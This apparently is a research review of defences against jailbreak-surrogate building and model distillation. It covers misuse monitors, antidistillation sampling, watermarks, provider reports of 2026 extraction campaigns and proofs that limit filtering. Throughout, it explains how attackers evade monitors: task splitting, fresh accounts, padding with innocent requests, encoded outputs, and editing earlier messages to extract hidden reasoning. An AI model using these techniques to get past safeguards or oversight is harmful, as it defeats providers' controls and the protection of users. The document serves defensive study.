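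None of this helps much against someone building a surrogate. An attacker searching against the target has to try many versions of one input, while someone collecting training data gains more from varied queries and has little reason to repeat them. Chen and colleagues state that their approach cannot detect an attack prepared offline, and Li and colleagues leave attacks through a surrogate to adversarial training.

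Near-duplicate detection might still be useful when the finished prompts arrive. Mu and colleagues sent three prompts per harmful request. That is too few for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries, but perhaps enough for one that works within two to six queries, depending on how much text the three prompts shared. A chat provider would also have to allow for the many ordinary users who reword a question and send it again.

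### Monitoring users of language models

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), applied cross-request monitoring to language models. To test task splitting, they needed questions that well-guarded models refuse and that weaker, unguarded models can't answer. From 4,800 candidates they kept 50 on biology, along with some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly. An attacker got correct answers to 18.7% with the best of four jailbreaks and 50.6% by splitting the questions.

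The researchers then tested whether a detector could tell requests derived from these questions apart from requests derived from similar questions that models answer freely. They measured the detector's performance with the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | What it judges | AUROC on split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as released | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 trained on examples of the attack | One request | 0.76 |
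| The same model with a record of past requests | One user | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B with a record of past requests | One user | 0.86 |

The record holds each user's 30 requests with the highest harm scores, however old they are. A language model reads them together and decides whether they indicate misuse. An earlier version read only the user's latest requests, so an attacker could defeat it by sending enough innocent requests to displace the suspicious ones. Keeping the most suspicious requests solves that problem, but padding with innocent requests still raised the false positive rate significantly.

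A person building a surrogate sends almost entirely harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 78 of Mu and colleagues' 20,000 harmless questions, so a record of 30 requests would have contained only false alarms. A legitimate customer who sent as many questions would probably have a similar record. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested users with at most 400 requests, so their results don't show how well the monitor would work on users who send 20,000.

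#### Accounts that nobody can link

The record also works only if the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, from August 2026, examines what happens when it can't. The researchers built 91 harmful programming tasks that commercial models refuse. Completing them takes 365 separate pieces of functionality, each of which also has ordinary uses. The researchers then produced 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces and added a large amount of unrelated traffic.

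The researchers allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same functionality and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The best realistic monitor that met both limits let 97.64% of attacks succeed. They also gave one monitor perfect information about which piece each request would provide. It stopped every attack when it counted pieces across all traffic, but it also blocked 22.34% of the harmless requests for the same functionality. Attackers who used a new account for every request always succeeded when the monitor counted pieces separately for each account.

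Stricter settings gave more protection at a very high price. On a separate group of tasks, the researchers chose the best monitor and threshold with hindsight:

| Harmless requests for the same functionality that the monitor blocks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96.29% |
| 10% | 60.25% |
| 65.40% | 0% |

The share of harmless requests a monitor had to block depended heavily on how ordinary users behaved. In one simulation, the monitor knew exactly what each request would provide and blocked the first request for a key piece from any new account. If ordinary users asked for that piece from established accounts, the monitor could stop every attack by blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests. If they used a new identity each time, as attackers did, it had to block 17.54%.

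Two simple monitors held the attack success rate to 8.75% and 0% for a single attempt in the settings that suited them best, but after one retry about 99% of attacks succeeded against both. The researchers assembled the traffic themselves, so these results don't predict success rates on a real service, but they show how much a monitor depends on linking accounts.

#### From split tasks to surrogates

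The problem of linking accounts also applies to surrogate building. An attacker who spreads 20,000 questions over 200 accounts sends only 100 from each, which is normal for an ordinary user. The overlap with innocent traffic is probably greater than for split tasks, because a split task requires certain pieces of functionality, while a surrogate can be trained on almost any ordinary question.

Blocking a few requests does less against an attacker training a surrogate than against one splitting a task into pieces. A split task fails if the attacker can't get one necessary piece, but someone collecting training data can replace a missing answer with another. The provider would have to stop most of the collection to have much effect.

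Surrogate building is easier to resist than task splitting in one respect, because it takes many more requests. The programming tasks needed about four requests each, while Mu and colleagues collected 1,000 or 20,000 answers. If a provider limited each new account to 100 questions, an attacker could complete a split task with one account but would need ten accounts to collect 1,000 answers and 200 to collect 20,000. Identity checks and payment requirements would make each account more expensive. Detecting the collection late would still be of some use, because the attacker would not yet have trained the surrogate or sent the finished prompts.

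### False alarms when attackers are rare

Suppose a service has one million accounts, ten of which are building a surrogate. A detector catches 90% of the culprits and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags nine culprits and about 1,000 of the 999,990 innocent accounts. The share of flagged accounts that are guilty is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all accounts that are guilty, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Here it is about 0.9%, or one account in 112.

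A provider that banned every flagged account would therefore ban about 111 innocent customers for each attacker. Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch only one more attacker. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine in every million innocent accounts, for half of the flagged accounts to belong to attackers.

A second check can reduce the problem. If it catches 90% of the remaining culprits and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent accounts, about eight culprits and ten innocent customers remain flagged. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A company that sends thousands of varied questions for its own research could look suspicious on volume, timing and content at once.

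If each of the ten attackers used 100 accounts, a detector that performed as well as before would flag 900 of their accounts and 999 innocent ones, so nearly half of its flags would be right. But it would probably perform much worse, because each account would show only a hundredth of the activity.

Laboratory tests are usually too small to establish the very low false positive rates that this requires. For the digit classifier, Juuti and colleagues simulated 15 innocent clients, none of whom triggered an alarm. With so few clients, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. Even a low rate per query can add up to a high rate per account. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary queries would trigger it. If these errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 queries would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

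A provider might therefore respond to a flag with a closer look or an identity check, which harms an innocent customer less than a ban would. Providers' own reports give some idea of how detection works in live services.

### Changing the answers

The provider could also make everyone's answers less useful for training, so that it doesn't have to identify who is training a copy. The simplest way is to withhold token probabilities, which some services partly reveal to developers. A copy trained on these probabilities gets information about the tokens the target could have produced instead, which is missing from the text alone.

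Withholding the probabilities is easy and inconveniences only customers who use them, for example to estimate a model's confidence. But it can't stop attacks that don't need them, such as the one by Mu and colleagues, who trained their surrogates on the text of the answers. *D-ADD* describes the same limit for image classifiers, where altering the probabilities gives almost no protection if the attacker uses only the most likely label.

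#### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) developed *Antidistillation Sampling* for models that show users their intermediate reasoning. The method alters the text itself. It is meant to keep each token plausible as part of the target's answer but make any model trained on the text worse at some task.

The provider doesn't know which model the attacker will train, so it uses a model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Let θ_P be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ_P) its error on a task, such as a large set of maths problems. Training the proxy on a token x would move its parameters slightly and change this error. For a small training step, the change is proportional to

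Δ(x) = ⟨∇ℓ(θ_P), ∇ log p(x | context; θ_P)⟩

The first gradient is the direction that increases the error fastest, and the second is the direction in which training on x moves the parameters. If their inner product is positive, training on x makes the proxy worse.

Calculating this directly would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary each time the target writes one. The researchers avoid this by making two altered copies of the proxy in advance, one slightly worse at the task and one slightly better. If g is the gradient ∇ℓ(θ_P) and ε is a small number, they estimate the effect as

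Δ̂(x) = [log p(x | context; θ_P + εg) − log p(x | context; θ_P − εg)] / 2ε

A token gets a positive score if the worse copy considers it more likely than the better copy does. The target, with parameters θ_T, then chooses its next token with probability proportional to

exp(log p(x | context; θ_T)/τ + λΔ̂(x))

where τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1 and the target would normally choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ̂ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, the probability of the second rises to about 57%. Both tokens were reasonable choices, but the target now favours the one that is worse for a student.

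In one test, the target scored 72% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a copy trained on its ordinary output scored 52%. With antidistillation sampling, the copy's score fell to as low as 40%, while the target's accuracy fell by 4%. Making the target's choices more random, with the same loss of accuracy, left the copy at about 52%. The copy came from a different model family than the provider's proxy, so the provider did not need to guess the attacker's model correctly.

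The method harmed the target more on maths. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that it reduced a copy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 40%, but also lowered the target's accuracy by 20%, a loss few paying customers would accept. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also found that the method slowed the target down and sometimes made it switch to another language while reasoning about an English question. The final answer could still be correct, so a test of accuracy alone would miss these problems.

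Attackers can also adapt. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested a copy that gave more weight to the answers it could learn most from, and found antidistillation sampling substantially less effective than earlier tests had suggested. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the method broke easily when the copy, a small Qwen model, also received reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may be more useful to a competitor who wants a capable model than to someone preparing a jailbreak, because it could make the copy more capable but less like the target.

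Newer methods try to reduce the harm to customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning instead of altering how each token is chosen. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this raised the target's accuracy by up to 34.7% and reduced the copy's to about 10%, close to chance. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so the text stays coherent and the attacker is less likely to notice. According to *The Distillation Game*, however, earlier rewriting methods had not been tested against a copy that gives more weight to the most useful answers.

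All these methods protect visible reasoning. A provider that already hides its model's reasoning can alter only the final answers, which customers pay for and read closely. Mu and colleagues' surrogates learnt from ordinary answers, so a provider would have to degrade those answers to hinder such training.

#### Watermarks that a copy inherits

Watermarking doesn't make copying harder but may provide evidence of it. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, in a way that depends on the preceding tokens, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If a text has N tokens, of which G come from the favoured half, the test statistic is

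z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

A copy trained on such text may learn the same preference. If a suspected copy writes 1,000 tokens and 560 come from the favoured half, z is about 3.8. Ordinary text would score that high by chance about once in 13,000 tests.

It is less clear whether a copy reliably inherits the watermark. In *RAPID*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed such defences for image-generation services. They warn that ordinary watermarks may not survive further training, and are uncertain whether any trace remains detectable after distillation.

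A watermark also proves copying only if someone can query the copy or obtain its output. This may work against a competitor, who has to offer the copied model to customers to profit from it. But a person preparing a jailbreak can keep the surrogate on a private computer, which leaves the provider with nothing to test even if the watermark survived.

The finished prompt is the one possible exception, since the surrogate may have written part of it. But a prompt is usually too short for a reliable test. If 56 of 100 tokens came from the favoured half, that would be the same 56% as before, but chance alone would produce it more than one time in ten. Innocent users also paste the model's answers into their next requests, so a watermark in a prompt would not be suspicious in itself.

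### Poorer copies and jailbreak transfer

No one appears to have tested whether antidistillation sampling, watermarking or withholding token probabilities reduces the transfer of jailbreaks between language models. Savani and colleagues measured accuracy on maths and general knowledge. Wang and colleagues, who build a distortion into the component that produces the final image, measured the quality of the images the copied model produced. These measures suit a provider worried about competitors, but a surrogate can be bad at maths and still respond to a jailbreak as the target does.

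The closest evidence comes from Juuti and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers. Copies trained on probabilities agreed with the original hardly more often than copies trained on labels alone, but manipulated images made using the probability-trained copies transferred better in every set-up. Withholding probabilities would therefore have reduced transfer while barely lowering agreement with the original, the usual measure of a copy's quality. Another defence could make the copy much less capable without reducing transfer at all.

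Transfer may be easy to disrupt, since changing only the training method made Mu and colleagues' surrogate useless against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Altered answers might have a similar effect. However, the same change in training method raised the success rate against GPT-4o mini.

Antidistillation sampling could in principle target transfer directly, because Savani and colleagues let the provider choose almost any measure for ℓ. The provider could measure how much the proxy's internal representations differ from the target's, instead of errors in maths. But Angell and colleagues did not establish that similar representations cause transfer, so a defence that kept the representations different might leave the attacker's success rate unchanged.

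## Providers' reports of distillation campaigns

Researchers test detectors on traffic they generate themselves, but Anthropic and OpenAI have described real campaigns to copy their models. Both companies attribute these campaigns largely to developers of competing models, and no provider appears to have reported a surrogate built to prepare jailbreaks. Their reports are still the best public evidence of what a provider can detect while someone collects answers from a live service.

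### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

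Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several more campaigns, including the largest the company has measured. The table compares each campaign with the 20,000 answers that Mu and colleagues used to train their larger surrogates. Most of the counts are minimums.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Multiple of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 7.5 |
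| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 170 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 650 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 7,550 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 1,150 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 170 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 605 |

The February campaigns stood out because their requests were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, mainly programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts also sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Moonshot used several types of account, which made coordination harder to recognise, but the requests' metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was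 still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

OpenAI published its own account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The operators wanted protected reasoning and began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests with a recognisable extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that these were attempts and that OpenAI gave no success rate. OpenAI then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and, according to The Tribune, had stopped the campaign completely by 28 July.

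The 16,000 requests average about four per user over two days. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or five to six per account per day. Many ordinary users send more, so the volume on a single account would have revealed little. Alibaba operated much more conspicuously, sending nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

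### Attribution and replies

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence. OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators worked for the same organisation, but attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said at the time that he could not yet judge whether Moonshot had copied his company's models in this way. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's later accusations, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. China's government has publicly rejected the claims. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn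 authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI hold the traffic records and publish only selected details. Both companies also have a commercial interest, because they sell access to their models and compete with many leading Chinese models that are free to download. Anthropic uses its February report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, and OpenAI supports tighter restrictions and a law that would let the US government sanction foreign organisations that copy American models. The accusations may still be true, but these interests give the companies a reason to publicise the largest campaigns and describe them in alarming terms.

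Independent researchers have confirmed part of the technical account. In early July they extracted hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and published the results as *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. The same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. This supports the claim that the weakness was real and that the companies fixed it, at least against those attacks, but it does not show who had exploited it.

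The counts also omit anything the companies failed to detect. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. A developer that buys saved conversations does not need to send the provider any requests. The published signals therefore come only from campaigns that were detected, and undetected campaigns may look quite different.

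### How much smaller a surrogate can be

The three campaigns in Anthropic's February report ranged from 150,000 to 13 million exchanges. Mu and colleagues' surrogates needed only 1,000 or 20,000 answers, so the campaigns were between 7.5 and 13,000 times as large. Alibaba's campaign was about 151,000 times as large as the set of answers the smaller surrogate needed. At its peak rate, it would have collected 20,000 answers in about ten minutes.

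This difference in scale greatly weakens the signals that exposed the campaigns. A collection of 1,000 questions, for example, can't contain tens of thousands of variations of one prompt. If the attacker sent as few requests per account as Moonshot did over those ten days, 18 accounts would be enough for 1,000 questions and about 360 for 20,000.

The campaign closest in size to the data collection needed for a surrogate is the one OpenAI reported, with 16,000 requests in two days. OpenAI found it, but the requests asked for something that ordinary customers rarely need, and many followed a pattern that OpenAI could search for. This does not necessarily show that providers can detect a similar number of harmless questions about everyday subjects, which have no such pattern.

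The comparison may also underestimate how many answers an attacker needs. Mu and colleagues' successes with 1,000 and 20,000 answers were mostly against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a surrogate of a current model might need many more. If it needed a million, the attack would be larger than two of the campaigns in the table, and the providers' methods would be much more relevant.

The trade in saved conversations could make these attacks harder to detect, because an attacker could train a surrogate on conversations bought from a reseller instead of collecting them from the provider's model. The provider's first chance to notice the attack would then be the finished prompt. Nobody appears to have tested whether a surrogate trained on other people's conversations would produce jailbreaks that transfer.

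### Defences for protected reasoning

Most of the countermeasures announced in the autumn of 2026 protect the model's reasoning, which is valuable to a competitor because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The operators in July reused encrypted reasoning in a different conversation and tried to make a model write it out in readable form, without breaking the encryption. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did much the same with Claude.

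#### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports a reduction of around 90% to 99% in the data collected by distillers. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits the movement of reasoning between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and restricts persistent offenders through bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

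Since the release of Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic has prevented new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that precede Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Attackers had often edited that earlier text to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards, according to one of its help pages.

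The estimate of 90% to 99% is wide, since distillers would still get between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of reasoning for every million they used to extract. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and the estimate depends on how well the company recognises distillers. If some of them moved to accounts that Anthropic hasn't identified, or began buying saved conversations, the data they collected would not be counted and the defences would look more effective than they are.

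Anthropic also reports a false positive rate below 0.1%. The base-rate problem is less severe for distillation than for surrogates, because distillers send so many requests that a larger share of the flags will be correct. But false positives cost customers money, because Anthropic charges for blocked requests. Some developers have also had to change their software. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

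#### OpenAI's measures

On 20 November, OpenAI published the results of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had released three days earlier. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, attempts to recover the model's reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate for recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

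OpenAI combined several measures to prevent the extraction of its model's reasoning. It trained the model on attacks that had worked before, so that it would refuse to reveal its reasoning but still explain its answers when a user asked. One classifier checks requests for extraction attempts, while others check the output, including the values the model passes to outside tools, for leaked reasoning. The system also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone rewrites an earlier message. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the reasoning.

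The most detailed press account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from a Japanese news site. It describes an internal OpenAI test in which six AI models played the attacker and adapted to the target's behaviour, using only information available to an outside user. OpenAI calls the evaluation adaptive, but it was less demanding than one in which the attackers know how the safeguards work. OpenAI also changed the model and the safeguards together, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the fall in the attack success rate.

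An average success rate can hide one attacker that does much better than the rest. If the six attacking models made equal numbers of attempts and five of them always failed, an average of 0.2% would mean that the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time. Real attackers look for such exceptions. Anthropic observed one laboratory send more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then use the few successful ones in a larger campaign. Even when the average is very low, providers therefore need to notice quickly when one technique starts to work. OpenAI recommends that developers keep a record of successful attacks and repeat them after every update.

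If the test results held on the live service, a million attempts to recover earlier reasoning would yield about 2,000 successes instead of 540,000. That would be a serious obstacle for a competitor who needs a very large collection. OpenAI's post does not give the share of legitimate requests that the new safeguards wrongly block, as 日本時事新聞 notes, so their effect on customers cannot be compared with that of Anthropic's safeguards. They do create a problem for developers, who often shorten a long conversation by replacing earlier messages with a summary. When they do this, the system now discards the later reasoning. The model must then redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI offers a compression tool that avoids this.

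### Why a surrogate can do without the reasoning

Mu and colleagues trained their surrogates on ordinary answers, which Anthropic and OpenAI still give to every customer. A defence that stopped every attempt to extract reasoning would not have affected that training data. The reductions reported by the two companies are therefore evidence about capability copying, but they don't measure how hard it is to prepare a stealthy transfer jailbreak.

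An experiment by OpenAI gives some idea of what a model can gain from training on another model's visible output alone. The researchers had a model of about Astra's level complete programming and defensive security tasks. They trained one copy of a smaller model on what a customer normally sees, including summaries of the reasoning, and another on the full reasoning. They then gave both copies a little reinforcement learning and tested their hacking ability on two benchmarks. With the largest computing budget, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench and 38.4% on SEC-bench Pro, compared with 26.2% and 30.6% for the copy trained on summaries.

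Full reasoning was clearly more useful at that budget, but at a much smaller budget the copy trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, with 18.0% against 13.6%. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills, and it plans to repeat the experiment with other models and training methods. The results don't suggest that hiding the reasoning makes visible output useless for training, and they concern hacking skill rather than the transfer of jailbreaks.

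Hiding a model's reasoning about its safety rules might stop some jailbreaks from transferring, and OpenAI's new safeguards make that reasoning harder to extract. To test this, researchers would have to train one surrogate model on the target's final answers and another on its full reasoning, then compare how often jailbreaks developed on each surrogate work on the target.

### Account checks and bans

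Account-level measures are more relevant to a surrogate because they don't depend on what the attacker asks for. In February, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. By September, it could require users to verify their identity when it detected signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed. OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign. Since 20 November, it has required anyone who resells direct access to its models to apply for approval first.

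OpenAI says its weekly enforcement against unauthorised distillation has covered thousands to tens of thousands of accounts. This suggests that operators can replace accounts easily. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Just Security reports that replacement accounts appeared within hours in the earlier campaigns. In a separate case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

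Anthropic has responded by trying to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove the whole network at once. This probably works better than banning accounts one by one, but the delay gives the operator more time to collect answers. A few extra days may not help a competitor who needs millions of exchanges much, but someone who needs 20,000 could finish in that time.

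Most of these checks look for fraud, such as false identities, stolen payment cards and hidden locations. A person in a supported country who pays for 20,000 answers with their own card would trigger none of them. Identity checks could still discourage that person, because the finished jailbreak prompt would come from an account under their real name. For this to work, the provider would have to inconvenience every new customer by verifying them before it had any reason to suspect them.

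### Sharing indicators between providers

Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI shares such indicators with other model providers, and it reported the July campaign through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has published recommendations for detecting and preventing distillation.

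It makes sense for providers to share information about these campaigns because the same operators and proxy networks appear on several services. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Zhipu used another American company's leading model to solve hacking exercises and Claude to grade the solutions, so neither provider could have seen the whole operation from its own records. In some of the February cases, other companies' observations of the same actors helped Anthropic identify them.

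Many customers reach the models through cloud companies' platforms, and an attacker can choose the platform with the weakest checks. OpenAI worked with outside providers to stop accounts whose traffic passed through them in July. It says its next step is to give partner-hosted versions of its models the same protections as its own services.

A lone attacker with a surrogate gives providers much less to share. The attacker copies the model of the company they intend to target, so other providers may never receive the traffic. Shared indicators would help if the attacker used a proxy network that another company had already identified. Sharing might also help after the first attack, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. A provider that recognised the finished prompt could warn the others, who could add it to their filters' training data.

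## Theoretical limits on filtering and detection

Several proofs, most based on cryptography, set limits on what a monitor or filter can achieve, although better monitoring would presumably reveal more distillation campaigns than Anthropic and OpenAI have reported. Other proofs guarantee that a defence will work against certain changes to a prompt. All these proofs rest on assumptions that a real chat service only partly meets.

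### Learning in front of an observer

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) consider a learner who can ask for the value of an unknown function at any input, while an observer sees every query and reply. Their example is a biologist who has to run her experiments in public but wants to be the only person who learns from them. A provider that monitors a customer's questions is in the observer's position.

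A covert learning algorithm must give the learner a good approximation of the function. It must also be secret, meaning that a program with only random examples of the function can fake a record of the queries and replies that no efficient program can tell from the real one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The secrecy requirement makes the real queries computationally indistinguishable from random ones, so any difference between them would take too long to find.

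The method is easiest to see with a parity function, which takes a string of bits and returns 1 if the number of ones in certain positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the function checks positions 1 and 3 of a four-bit string, and the learner wants its value at 1000. She already has a random example, 0110, with the value 1. She adds the two strings bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and sends the result, 1110. The reply is 0. She adds the known value of 1 and gets 1, the correct value at 1000, without having sent that string.

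An observer who remembered the random example could undo this simple mask. The real algorithm therefore mixes many random examples and adds some noise:

query sent = q ⊕ s_1x_1 ⊕ … ⊕ s_nx_n ⊕ e

Here ⊕ is bit-by-bit addition, q is the query the learner cares about, x_1 to x_n are random inputs whose values she knows, s_1 to s_n are secret bits that determine which of those inputs are included, and e is a string with few ones. The learner knows the secret bits, so she can remove the mask's effect from the reply, apart from some noise. The observer would have to recover a secret from noisy sums, a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN). The proofs assume that no efficient program can solve it.

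Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learning is possible for noisy parity functions and for decision trees of moderate size, which reach an answer through a branching series of questions about the input. They also prove it for finding which parities over a few bits best match an arbitrary function. The last two results need a stronger version of the LPN assumption, under which the problem stays hard even for programs with much more time.

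Karchmer applied this to the copying of commercial models in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence tries to detect copying from the distribution of a customer's queries. It is complete if innocent customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops copiers. The main theorem covers models that a moderate-sized decision tree could compute. If the stronger LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness, because the attacker's queries look like an innocent customer's. A monitor that flags 0.1% of customers who send random inputs will also flag only about 0.1% of covert learners.

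#### Distance from language models

Nobody has proved the theorem for language models. It also assumes that innocent customers send inputs resembling the masked queries, which are random strings of bits. Random strings of words would stand out on a chat service. Karchmer extended covert learning to inputs whose features take different values with different probabilities, but only if the features are independent of each other and the function depends on very few of them. Words in a sentence depend heavily on their neighbours. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory to learning from quantum data, which does not make it more applicable to chat assistants.

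A more basic difference is that covert learning is useful only when the learner can't learn enough from random examples. With language models, a learner seems to get a great deal from ordinary examples. Mu and colleagues trained their surrogates on plain, harmless instructions, so they had nothing to disguise. A provider has trouble recognising such questions simply because they look ordinary, and the theorem isn't needed to explain this. Researchers have observed this difficulty but haven't proved it. Karchmer also shows how a monitor could offer provable security for a model that is hard to learn from ordinary examples, but language models don't seem to be hard to learn this way, so the result probably wouldn't help their providers.

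The theorem covers only defences that analyse queries, not identity checks, payment records or altered answers. *Model Privacy* (2025) offers a separate theory of defences against copying and analyses the trade-off between a model's usefulness and its secrecy. Canetti and Karchmer describe a version of covert learning in which the observer tampers with the replies and the learner uses examples she trusts to detect the tampering. Someone copying a commercial model usually has no such examples, because every answer comes from the provider.

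### Limits on judging meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine filters that judge a text's meaning rather than its wording. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is of a forbidden kind. A filter that had to block all malicious code would face this task. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and they accept that it doesn't technically apply to real ones, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the task is also hard in practice.

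The second result does apply to answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can transform its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, and that the user may know how to reverse the transformation. A transformed harmful text is then as harmful as the original. Suppose a model could give only four answers, one of them harmful. Each of the three harmless answers could be code for the harmful one, so a filter that sees only the answer can't be certain that any of them is safe. The same reasoning works for any number of answers, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything.

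This standard is so strict that it treats a weather report as harmful because some user might have agreed on a code that gives it a harmful meaning. Glukhov and colleagues note that real models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, and that an attacker usually wouldn't know in advance which answers the filter permits. Cunningham and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy when models disguise their answers.

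Glukhov and colleagues also consider task splitting. In the worst case, a filter that permits only two different answers could still leak a forbidden text at one bit per conversation. The proof shows that this leak is possible, but at eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, and an input filter might recognise the instructions in any of them.

### Limits on filters that are weaker than the model

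A filter normally has to use much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that such a filter can fail because of this difference. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working together.

In a small version of one puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77, and ends with 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can get the answer faster. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. The proof assumes that with far larger numbers, anyone who doesn't know the two factors has to do all the squaring, one step after another.

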